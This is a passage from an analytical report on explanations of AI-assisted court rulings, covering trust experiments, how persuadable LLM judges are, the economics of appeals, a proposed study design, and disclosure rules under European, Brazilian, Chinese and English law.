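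Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a nutrition app, giving three groups of ten people no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanation was that the app needed users' details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people without an explanation said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who read the empty explanations and ten who read the real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who had real ones.

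Thirty people, all with a background in IT, are too few to settle much, and other results point the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. In the much larger German experiment by Esch and colleagues, a list of factors that told people almost nothing new did not raise trust.

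The Dublin study could test whether the form of a reason is enough to raise trust by giving some people an empty explanation, a comparison Eiband and colleagues recommend. An irrelevant text would show only whether any extra reading raises trust. The empty explanation could state that the system recommended this result because its analysis of the case supported it. If that sentence raised cognitive trust as much as the real explanations did, the information in them would have added nothing to that trust. This result would also be a problem for the view that explanations work by showing respect, because it would mean that people felt respected by a court that had told them nothing.

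A second change would test whether explanations help people notice errors. Half the participants could lose after a sound recommendation. The other half could lose after one in which the software had misread a receipt, and their explanation would let a careful reader spot the mistake. A good explanation should lower the intention to appeal in the first group and raise it in the second. If the intention fell equally in both, the explanations would be calming people without helping them notice errors.

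### When the better advocate wins

An explanation can cite true facts and still hide how easily the recommendation could have gone the other way. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 real cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could disagree about the right answer.

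Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty other set-ups, including several versions of the same models, acted as judges. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. For any pair of advocates, they measured persuadability as

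|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25, which is how far its win rate exceeds one half.

On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. (The formula counts any imbalance as persuasion, so with about 100 trials per pair, chance alone would produce a score of around 0.04. The lowest figures are therefore probably a little too high.)

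Judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, so some of this effect may be healthy. Advocate models given the arguments from the real case beat the same models without them in all eight comparisons, although usually by a small margin. This suggests that legal content played some part. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate with the judge models, and neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges and do not claim to know how persuadable a good judge should be.

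Letting the order of the arguments affect the result is harder to defend, because the order has no legal significance. When the researchers repeated some trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the model. The large commercial models did best, at 11% to 18%. The cases were hard and most of the models are about a year old, so newer models may well be more stable in routine cases. The researchers also noticed that a model occasionally wrote reasoning that favoured one party and then named the other as the winner.

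Suppose the tenant wrote their own submission and the landlord had a solicitor. The software recommends ruling for the landlord, and its explanation is that the tenant had no photographs. Even if that is true, an honest explanation would also have to include whether the recommendation stayed the same after changes that should not matter. The court could swap the order of the submissions, rewrite both in the same plain style, and run the software ten times on each version. It might then report that the software favoured the landlord in nine of the ten runs with the original submissions but only five with the rewritten ones. The tenant would learn that the solicitor's drafting may have made the difference, and the judge would know not to rely on the recommendation.

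This matters even when a human judge makes the final decision. Like Meliniotis, Suttle worries that such software will influence judges who are short of time, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal AI tool to measure and disclose how persuadable it is. A general figure would help a court choose its software, but the tenant would still need to know what happened in their own case.

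### Checking the reasons instead of the machine

A good reply to much of this is that people can check stated reasons even when those reasons are incomplete. Zerilli and colleagues point out that human judges' stated reasons may be incomplete too. The tenant can produce the receipt for the gas bill, and an appeal court can decide whether the lease made the tenant responsible for gas. Both checks work the same way whether the reason first came from a judge, a clerk or a computer. Similarly, the sociologist Elena Esposito, cited by Namazov and colleagues, holds that the decision needs to be explained, not the machine's internal processes.

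This works well for rulings that depend on documents and clear rules, provided the judge adopts the reasons and has checked them. It works less well for a risk score, because the reason is the prediction itself, and a defendant has no document to prove that they would have come back to court. It also fails in the close cases that Suttle and Lillis used, where good lawyers can write sound reasons for either result. Checking those reasons would not reveal that the software had favoured whichever side it read first. It also would not reveal that the tenant's postcode had counted against them, if the missing photographs were enough to justify the ruling.

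The comparison with human judges also leaves out that a program can be rerun. If a court has kept the same version and the original inputs, it can run the case again in minutes with the arguments in a different order, which it can't do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. Requiring more evidence about the software than about the judge is therefore not necessarily a double standard, since the extra evidence takes little effort to get.

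## Whether fewer appeals are a good result

The Dublin participants who got an explanation were less inclined to appeal. A court with a backlog would welcome that, and so would a landlord who has won a case against a tenant. But if the ruling was wrong, an appeal may be the tenant's only way to correct it, so it matters which rulings go unappealed.

### What appeals do

The Law Commission (2023), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, lists five functions of criminal appeals: guarding against wrongful convictions, remedying unfair trials, making the law more consistent, encouraging better decisions by making them open to review, and allowing the law to develop. Civil appeals serve much the same functions in disputes about money, homes and children.

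Some of these benefits go to people outside the case. If a tenant persuades an appeal court that a judge may not rely on an AI summary without opening the file, later litigants benefit too, but the tenant bears the cost and risk of the appeal. Courts have only recently started using these tools, so if explanations satisfy most people who lose early cases, such questions could take years to reach an appeal court.

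An appeal can also uncover a mistake that the appellant missed. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *A Review of the Year in the Court of Appeal, Criminal Division* (2026), the court's staff are often the first to notice that a sentence is unlawful, sometimes when the person has appealed only against the conviction.

Appeals also have considerable drawbacks. In 2024 the Court of Appeal's Civil Division took an average of 14 weeks to decide whether to allow an appeal to go ahead, and another 29 weeks to start hearing it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). Meanwhile the winner doesn't know whether the ruling will stand. The Law Commission acknowledges that appeals are in tension with finality, the lawyers' term for the value of ending a dispute. Weak appeals also delay strong ones. In the Criminal Division, a sharp rise in applications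 from people without lawyers has contributed to longer waits.

### Why the loser's knowledge matters

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Steven Shavell (1995) explained why appeals may be a cheaper way to deal with mistakes than spending more on every trial to prevent them. Litigants often know something about whether the court got their case wrong. If those with good grounds appeal and the others don't, the court system only has to review a small set of cases in which mistakes are likely.

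Suppose a tenant has lost a claim for a £1,500 deposit, and an appeal would cost £500. If the ruling was wrong, the appeal has a 70% chance of success and is worth 0.7 × £1,500, or £1,050, on average. If the ruling was right, the chance is 10% and the appeal is worth £150. A tenant who knows whether the ruling was right will appeal only if it was wrong.

Suppose instead that the tenant can't tell whether the ruling is wrong, and knows only that one ruling in ten is. The chance of success is then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10%, or 16%, which makes the appeal worth £240. This is less than the appeal costs, so a sensible tenant gives up even if the court made a mistake. An explanation revealing that the software misread a receipt would change the tenant's mind, so in this example a good explanation *increases* the number of appeals.

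Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, questioned whether the sorting would last. Shavell had assumed that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial. But if only people with good grounds appealed, a judge could infer from the appeal itself that the ruling was probably wrong. Judges who relied on this would allow nearly every appeal, which would give people with bad grounds a reason to appeal too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think the criticism damaged his analysis. Appeal courts are supposed to examine the ruling itself, so his assumption is reasonable for them. A more practical worry about AI-assisted rulings is that the tenant may know nothing about the software, even if they know a lot about the flat.

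Appeals can also improve rulings that nobody challenges. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the threat of an appeal makes judges decide more carefully, and that it can do so even if few people appeal. A low number of appeals may therefore be a sign that the threat is working. If explanations make losers less likely to appeal whatever the judge does, they weaken the threat. If they make mistakes easier to see, they strengthen it, and a judge has more reason to check what the software produced. (The threat could also backfire, if judges take less care because they expect a higher court to catch their mistakes.)

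### A thousand rulings

Suppose judges use AI in 1,000 rulings against people, and 100 of those rulings are wrong. The figures in this example are invented. Without an explanation, 30% of those people appeal, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court then tries two explanations, and each reduces appeals from 300 to 200.

| | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | All appeals |
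|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Explanation that deters everyone equally | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Explanation that helps people see errors | 135 | 65 | 200 |

The number of appeals cannot show whether an explanation helped. Both explanations lead to 200 appeals, but 80 wrong rulings go unchallenged with the one that deters everyone equally and only 35 with the one that helps people see errors, compared with 70 when the court explains nothing. An explanation that hid the software's mistakes could be worse than either and still lead to 200 appeals, with perhaps 190 against right rulings and 10 against wrong ones.

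The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, but it can also mislead. If only ten people appealed and all ten had received wrong rulings, every appeal would deserve to succeed, but 90 wrong rulings would stand. A better measure is the number of *successful* appeals per 1,000 rulings. If the appeal court is always right, that number is 30 without an explanation, 20 with the explanation that deters everyone equally and 65 with the explanation that helps people see errors. The comparison is fair only if the groups contain the same share of wrong rulings, which random assignment would ensure on average.

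An even fall in appeals can still be worthwhile. In the example, it saves 100 appeals but leaves 10 more mistakes uncorrected. On a simple calculation, that is a gain if correcting a mistake is worth less than ten times the cost of an appeal. If an appeal costs the court and both parties £3,000 in total, the break-even value of a correction is £30,000. The fall would then be worthwhile in disputes over deposits, but not in cases where people lose their homes or children. This calculation leaves out the benefits to later litigants, and anyone who shares Dworkin's view of rights would reject it entirely.

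The Post Office scandal shows that software can be faulty even when few people challenge it. Some people convicted on faulty data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had pleaded guilty, and the main series of Court of Appeal rulings on the convictions began only in 2021. Anyone who had judged Horizon in 2010 by the number of successful appeals would probably have thought it reliable.

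### Getting permission to appeal

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 52*, the rules for civil appeals in England and Wales, a losing party who needs permission to appeal can ask the judge who ruled against them and, if that judge refuses, the appeal court. The appeal court normally decides from the papers. If a court below the Court of Appeal refuses permission this way, the party usually has seven days to ask for a hearing, although some judges can prevent this if they consider the application totally without merit. The Court of Appeal holds a hearing only if the judge wants one.

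A tenant who lost before a district judge would usually appeal to a circuit judge. If the circuit judge refuses permission at a hearing, the tenant cannot appeal any further, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Court of Appeal (Civil Division) Guide 2025* (2025). If the circuit judge hears the appeal and rejects it, a further appeal normally has to raise an important point of principle or practice and have a real prospect of success.

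Other rules make it harder to challenge the software. The appeal court does not accept new evidence unless it orders otherwise, so a tenant who loses and then finds an expert to test the system may be unable to use the results. An appeal also doesn't suspend the ruling, so the tenant may have to pay the landlord in the meantime. The Court of Appeal charges £663 to apply for permission and £1,504 for an appeal that the lower court has already permitted, according to the July 2026 update to the government's guidance, *Appeal to the Court of Appeal Civil Division* (2025).

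There is a good economic argument for a permission stage. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concluded that it suits cases with a middling chance of success. If the chance is high, the court may as well hear the appeal without that stage, and if it is very low, the system should not allow an appeal at all.

The permission stage also affects how explanations change the number of full hearings. Suppose that in the thousand-rulings example judges give permission for 80% of the appeals against wrong rulings and 10% of the appeals against right ones. Without an explanation, the 300 applications lead to 51 full hearings. The explanation that deters everyone equally reduces that to 34. The one that helps people see errors increases it to about 66, because more of the applications challenge wrong rulings. A court that chose the explanation that led to the fewest hearings would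 therefore leave more wrong rulings uncorrected.

### How often challenges succeed

The official figures sometimes quoted to show how often courts get things wrong have to be read with care, partly because many of them concern decisions that no judge made. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* points out that most British tribunals settle disputes between individuals and the state. When a tribunal overturns a refusal of disability benefit, for example, it is correcting an official's decision.

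| Challenge | Who made the decision | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment appeals, final hearing | Tribunal | 2025/26 | 53% not dismissed |
| Crown Court convictions, appeals heard | Jury | 2016–17 | 36% allowed |
| Appeals from magistrates' courts | Magistrates | Recent | About 40% successful |
| Benefit appeals decided at a hearing | Official | April–June 2026 | 60% successful |
| Immigration and asylum appeals decided by a judge | Official | April–June 2026 | 38% allowed |

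The employment, benefit and immigration figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), which warns that the employment appeal data are under review. The benefit figure varies widely by type of benefit, from 45% for Universal Credit to 67% for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

A high success rate at a hearing may only mean that the court has already removed the weak cases. The conviction figures in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* (2018) illustrate this. In 2016–17 the Court of Appeal dealt with 850 applications for permission and refused 695. It allowed 78 of the 215 appeals it heard, which is 36%, but only about 9 for every 100 applications it dealt with. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, is more selective still. In 2024/25 it received 1,541 applications,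 and courts heard 27 appeals that it had referred and allowed 18.

Filters also block some good appeals. Older Ministry of Justice figures cover 124 civil appeals that went ahead only because the person asked again at a hearing after a judge had refused permission on paper. The Court of Appeal allowed 18 of them, or 15%. The figure is 23% if we include those that ended by agreement in the appellant's favour or went back to a lower court. People no longer have a right to such a hearing in the Court of Appeal.

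Magistrates' courts are different because defendants have an automatic right to a full rehearing in the Crown Court. The Independent Review of the Criminal Courts has recommended a permission stage there too. The Bar Council, which represents barristers and opposes changing these appeals, says about 40% of them succeed. A successful appeal doesn't prove that the magistrates made a mistake, since the Crown Court may hear different evidence.

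Transform Justice, a campaign group, argued that a sharp fall in appeals against magistrates' sentences did not necessarily mean sentencing was improving, because the success rate had stayed at 46%. For appeals against conviction, the success rate had risen from 37% in 2007 to 44% in 2015. Defendants who paid for a lawyer brought 64% of criminal appeals, far more than their share of defendants. The group suspected that cost and the risk of a heavier sentence were putting people off. Similarly, between April and June 2026, 17% of the immigration appeals that ended did so because the person had not paid the fee. An explanation of the AI would be another influence on whether people appeal, which already depends on money as well as the merits of the case.

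None of these figures measures how often AI-assisted rulings are wrong. People choose whether to appeal and judges choose which appeals to hear, so the success rate among the appeals that are heard could be far above or below the error rate among all rulings.

### From wanting to appeal to appealing

Nobody in the Dublin study had to fill in an appeal form. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust from trusting behaviour, and wanting to appeal should likewise be distinguished from appealing.

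The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) measured how far changes in intention carry over into behaviour. They combined 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then recorded their behaviour. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. The effect on behaviour was smaller when people had less control over it. Many of the experiments concerned health behaviours such as exercise. People have less control over appealing, which can require a judge's permission, so the effect on appeals may well be smaller than average.

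If the same ratio held in court, the estimated fall in the Dublin participants' intention to appeal would mean a change in behaviour of about 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose that people's inclination to appeal follows a bell curve and that those above a certain point appeal. Giving losers an explanation would then reduce the share who appeal from 30% to about 20%, as in the thousand-rulings example, or from 2% to about 1%.

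The lower starting point may be more realistic for many civil cases, because many people who lose do nothing. Of the 278,000 judgments that county courts in England and Wales made between January and March 2025, 92% were default judgments, which courts usually give when a defendant has not responded to the claim. Many of those defendants probably had no defence, but others may have been too frightened, busy or confused to reply.

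There is little field evidence on whether giving reasons changes how often people challenge decisions. The arbitration study by Lind and colleagues and their survey of dismissed workers both found that people who felt fairly treated were less likely to contest the decision, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to better or worse treatment. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits after a Michigan hospital system began telling patients openly about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. The offer of money may have mattered more than the explanation, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of the period. Sargeant's review for the Nuffield Foundation found no evidence even of this quality on people in the UK whose cases involved AI.

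### An experiment with something to lose

An experiment could settle much of this by varying both the explanation and whether the ruling contains an error, and by letting participants file real appeals. Each participant would get £5 for taking part and a £10 claim in a dispute over a deposit, with the lease, bills and receipts to read. A human adjudicator would use an AI's recommendation, and everyone would lose. For half the participants, the ruling would be correct because they had no receipt for a gas bill. The other half would have the receipt but lose because the AI misread it and the adjudicator followed its recommendation.

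Within each half, a third of the participants would get no explanation, a third would get a polite text with no information about their case, and a third would get a faithful outcome explanation that mentioned the gas bill. Anyone could appeal by returning the next day, filling in a short form and giving up £2 of their £5. A second adjudicator would check the documents and award the £10 if the ruling was wrong, so appealing would be worthwhile for anyone who thought they had more than a one-in-five chance of winning. After the study, the researchers would pay everyone who had wrongly lost, including those who had not appealed.

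The main result would be the appeal rate among people with wrong rulings minus the rate among people with right ones. In the thousand-rulings example, this gap is zero without an explanation or with the explanation that deters everyone equally, but 50 percentage points with the explanation that helps people see errors. If the faithful explanation and the polite text both reduced appeals without widening the gap, the effect would be mostly reassurance. With 350 people in each of the six groups, or 2,100 in total, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point change in the gap.

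The researchers could also ask half the participants, straight after the ruling, whether they intended to appeal. Comparing their answers with what they did the next day would show how much of the change in intention remained after a night's sleep and a £2 charge. Comparing them with the other half would show whether being asked had affected the result.

A field trial would be harder but possible. A court could randomly vary the explanation it sends with AI-assisted rulings and count successful appeals. It would have to keep its own records of how appeals end, because the official tables do not list withdrawn cases separately, according to *County Courts* (Sackman, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. If 6 rulings in 1,000 led to a successful appeal with one explanation and 3 in 1,000 with another, the trial would need nearly 8,000 rulings in each group to detect the difference.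 County courts in England and Wales held about 10,000 small-claims trials in the first three months of 2025, so a national trial could reach that size in about five months if judges used the same AI in all of them. The trial could compare two kinds of explanation, so everyone would still get one.

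## What courts must tell the parties about their use of AI

A tenant who loses a deposit claim in England has no clear right to know whether the judge used AI, or to receive either of the explanations that the Dublin study tested. Litigants in the European Union have more formal rights, but the strongest of them rarely applies when a human judge uses software to help make a ruling.

Besides a process explanation and an outcome explanation, a court could give an account of use, a statement of what the judge did with the AI. For example, a judge might write that Copilot summarised both sides' documents and that the judge then read the originals. This doesn't explain how Copilot works or how it produced the summary, but the tenant needs it before the other two explanations, because people can't ask about software they don't know the court used.

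### The duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that this includes a reasoned judgment. Judges must address arguments that could decide the case but need not address the rest, and how much they must write depends on the dispute. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a Spanish appeal court ended a tenant's lease without addressing his argument that the landlord had sued too late. The European Court found a violation because the argument, if correct, would have decided the case.

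English law has a similar rule. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that a judgment must make clear to the parties why one won and the other lost.

A judge can meet both standards without mentioning AI. If the judge explains that the tenant lost because there were no photographs of the flat, that reason is adequate whether it first came from the judge, a clerk or a language model. The duty requires the judge to explain the ruling to the tenant, but not to give a process or outcome explanation of the AI.

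Article 6 could give more to a tenant who already knows about the software. If the tenant argues before the ruling that the AI misread a receipt, and the receipt could change the result, the judge has to deal with the argument. Article 6 also entitles parties to see and comment on material submitted to influence the court. A risk score in a report to the judge seems to qualify. A summary that the judge requests from a chatbot is harder to classify, since it resembles a clerk's private notes, which parties normally do not see. A recommendation about who should win is more like a submission from an outsider.

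The case law does not yet settle what courts must tell the parties about their use of AI. In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function*, Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude that due process standards provide a broad basis for a right to an explanation but leave its scope and content unclear.

### A stricter duty for judges who use AI

One proposal from European legal scholarship would extend judges' duty to give reasons to cover their use of AI. Judges would have to state which system and version they used, at what stage and why, what its known limits are, how they checked the output, and whether it changed their first view of the case. If they used generative AI, they would also have to disclose their prompts and mark the passages it generated. They would always have to include a process explanation and, where necessary, add an outcome explanation.

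International guidelines also encourage courts to be open about their use of AI, though they do not bind judges. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts include transparency and traceability among their aims. The 2024 version of UNESCO's guidelines suggests that judges mark AI-generated text with quotation marks or citations.

The scholar who made the proposal concedes that it has serious drawbacks. Judges seldom have technical training, and a course in AI will not enable them to explain a complex model. The available methods of explanation are only approximate. Checking and describing every use of AI would take up much of the time the software was meant to save. Long technical passages could also make the reasons that matter to the parties harder to find, and judges might be held responsible for the software company's faults. Brazil and Mexico already require fuller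 reasons than Article 6 does, and people there often appeal merely because they disagree with the reasoning.

An honest account of how AI was used may also require the judge to say whether the ruling would have been different without it, which many judges will not know. For example, a judge who reads an AI summary before the file cannot go back and read the file without having seen the summary.

The objections about expertise and time apply mainly to outcome explanations. A court service could have specialists write one page about each approved system and attach it to every ruling in which a judge used that system, so a process explanation would take almost no extra work per case. Someone would have to produce and check a new outcome explanation for each ruling. The Dublin participants were nearly as reluctant to appeal after the process explanation as after the outcome explanation, so a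 court that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to provide both. But the tenant would need an outcome explanation to be able to find the misread receipt.

Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues (2021) suggest relying less on explanations and more on records. An organisation would document how it commissioned, designed and used a system, so that someone could review the whole process later. In court, the record for a single case could include the prompt, the model version, the documents the model received and the text it returned. The judge could keep such a record without understanding the model, and the software could create most of it automatically. The tenant would still need to know the record existed and have a way to see it.

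How much a judge should disclose may also depend on what the AI did. In *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making*, Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) used case law, real examples, and interviews with judges and lawyers to examine what judges must communicate and whether that information is accessible. They argue that judges who rely on AI predictions of behaviour should meet a stringent standard of transparency. That seems right for a bail decision, where the prediction may be the main reason for detaining someone, but unnecessary when a judge uses AI only to correct the spelling in a judgment.

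Judges cannot tell the parties how an AI tool works if they do not know themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score in sentencing even though the company that owned the tool kept secret how it weighed the factors. The court required reports containing such scores to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy. These warnings are only a small part of a process explanation, and they give a defendant reason to doubt the score but no way to check it.

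### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the clearest right to an outcome explanation. People can ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about them for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice clarified what that means on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check.

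The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result might be. The company could not refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

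In the tenant's case, this standard would require the court to disclose which information about them the system used and how it affected the recommendation. The disclosure might also show whether a receipt for the gas bill would have changed the result. This is close to the kind of explanation people liked best when the Delft researchers asked about a refused loan. A plausible story about the software would not satisfy the standard, because it concerns the principles *actually* applied.

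However, the right covers decisions that are solely automated, so it does not apply when a judge reads the file and makes up their own mind. European data protection authorities require the human involvement to be meaningful, meaning the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. A judge who signed every recommendation without reading it would not meet this requirement.

A litigant might also rely on the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, in which the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's production of a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. By analogy, an AI recommendation could count as an automated decision if the judge draws strongly on it. To make this argument, the litigant would have to show how heavily the judge relied on the software, which is very difficult without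 an account of how it was used.

The GDPR also lets member states restrict the right in order to protect judicial independence and proceedings, and it bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. A separate directive governs most data processing in criminal justice, and its provision on the right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions. A defendant given a risk score may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than a customer refused a phone contract.

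### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act deals with courts more directly. Under the Act, AI systems are high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, are not in this class.

The Act does not apply to courts in England, but two English examples show how fine its distinctions can be. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) describes using AI to anonymise finished judgments, which would be administrative under the Act. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Birss uses AI to check finished judgments for consistency. That is closer to the substance of the case, but the Act exempts systems that only improve the result of work a human has completed. It also exempts systems for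 preparatory tasks, and developers might try to use that exemption for summaries. Developers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they cannot exempt a system that profiles individuals.

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision has legal effects and, in their view, harms their fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the right can cover AI-assisted rulings. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must describe the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

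The first part of the explanation required by Article 86 covers how the court used the AI system. The judge's ordinary reasons might satisfy the second part. Legal scholars disagree about whether the court must also describe how the system works, and the wording does not clearly require it to explain why the system recommended a particular result. A tenant could therefore receive everything Article 86 requires without getting either of the explanations in the Dublin study.

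The Act's high-risk rules may not cover some systems that courts use. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what its developer intended it for, and developers of general-purpose assistants do not usually intend them for deciding cases. A court that put such an assistant to high-risk use could become legally responsible for it as though the court were the developer, but the court would first have to recognise that it had done so. A simple points formula may not count as AI under the Act at all, even though it is the easiest kind of system to explain faithfully.

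The Act also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Even if this rule covers judgments, a judge who revises and signs an AI draft would probably qualify for the exception.

Litigants will have to wait for most of this. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes AI used in courts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so litigants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

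### Brazil and China

The gaps also exist outside Europe. Metikoš and colleagues compared the law in the EU, Brazil and China for different uses of AI in court, from minor support to tasks that can affect the result. In all three, data protection and AI laws contain more explicit rights to an explanation than general due process standards do. But these laws often don't cover the uses of AI that most influence a case, and they give little guidance on what an explanation must contain.

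Brazil's data protection law entitles people to information about the criteria and procedures behind solely automated decisions, which excludes most rulings by human judges. China's equivalent lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In principle, both rights could yield a process explanation or an outcome explanation, but neither was written with AI that assists a judge in mind.

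In Brazil, a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to draft it, but requires the court's internal system to record the use automatically. This is close to what Cobbe and colleagues recommend, except that the losing party may never learn there is a record to ask for.

Even a clear right would meet practical obstacles. The doctoral dissertation *Enabling contestation* (2026), which covers the same three jurisdictions, lists several: some models are too opaque to explain faithfully, developers have trade secrets, and disclosure can create security risks. It argues that courts should deal with these problems while a system is being developed. A court has much more power to insist on disclosure before it signs a contract with a supplier than after a tenant has lost a case.

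### Must judges in England and Wales disclose their use of AI?

Judges generally don't have to tell the parties that they used AI. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment. The same section, on personal responsibility, says judges must always read the underlying documents. If they follow that rule, an AI summary is much less dangerous than Meliniotis fears. But a party who doesn't know about the summary has no reason to ask whether the judge read the originals.

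The October 2025 text was still the latest version when the judiciary issued its position statement a year later. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the statement complements that text. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. A steering group must also consider legal and ethical issues before judges can use a new product. The safeguards in that summary do not include a duty to tell the parties about the use of AI. The statement does commit the judiciary to transparency and open justice, as Rose notes, but so far this has mostly meant publishing general policies. The tenant can read these policies but cannot find out whether or how the judge in the case used AI.

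The government does not require courts to disclose their use of AI either. It leaves the matter to the independent judiciary, which has its own procedures and policies, according to *Courts* (Levitt, 2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but parties cannot use its right of access to learn how AI was used in judicial work, because the Data Protection Act 2018 exempts the judicial work of judges and courts from that right. British courts also do not have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the EU court decided it after Brexit.

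The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, spent much of 2026 considering who should have to declare their use of AI. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), expressly excluded judges. The council proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in a statement of case, the document that sets out a party's claim or defence, if a named lawyer took responsibility for it. It worried that more detailed declarations would prompt further questions and delay.

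The final report, published in October, kept to that approach but recommended declarations for evidence. Under these recommendations, which are not yet rules, witnesses of fact would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Expert witnesses would have to describe their use of AI in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

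If they become rules, the landlord's letting agent would have to declare that AI had not shaped their statement, but a judge who used AI to summarise that statement would not have to mention it. One argument for the difference is that a witness's evidence is valuable because it is in their own words, whereas a judge, like a lawyer, takes responsibility for a document and gives reasons that others can challenge. This argument is convincing when the AI has only tidied up a text, but less so when it recommends a result, because a recommendation is more like an expert's opinion than a lawyer's draft. The council's reason for making experts disclose their use of AI would then apply to the judge as well.

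Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service, criticises the present arrangements in *Delegated by default?*, a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, quotes Byrom's finding that the ways family judges use Copilot have emerged "piecemeal" through guidance, policy documents and speeches. Byrom also points out that Microsoft advises against any use of Copilot that might change someone's legal position. Summarising the evidence about where a child should live may go against that advice, while summarising emails clearly does not. Unless parents are told how the judge used Copilot, they cannot tell which of these the judge did.

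Some judges disclose their use of AI anyway, as the tax tribunal judge did in 2025. The disclosure took only a few lines and required no technical knowledge, but a losing taxpayer would not have learned from it what Copilot's summary left out.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover AI-assisted rulings? | What the losing party could get |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Yes | The judge's reasons, but neither kind of explanation of the AI |
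| GDPR right of access | Only if the judge's role was a formality, or perhaps if the judge drew strongly on the output | An outcome explanation, with some description of the process |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the system is high-risk | An account of use, and possibly a process explanation |
| Judicial guidance in England and Wales | Yes | Neither kind of explanation, and no account of use |
| Civil Justice Council's recommendations | No | Neither |
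| Proposed stricter duty | Yes | An account of use and a process explanation, with an outcome explanation where necessary |

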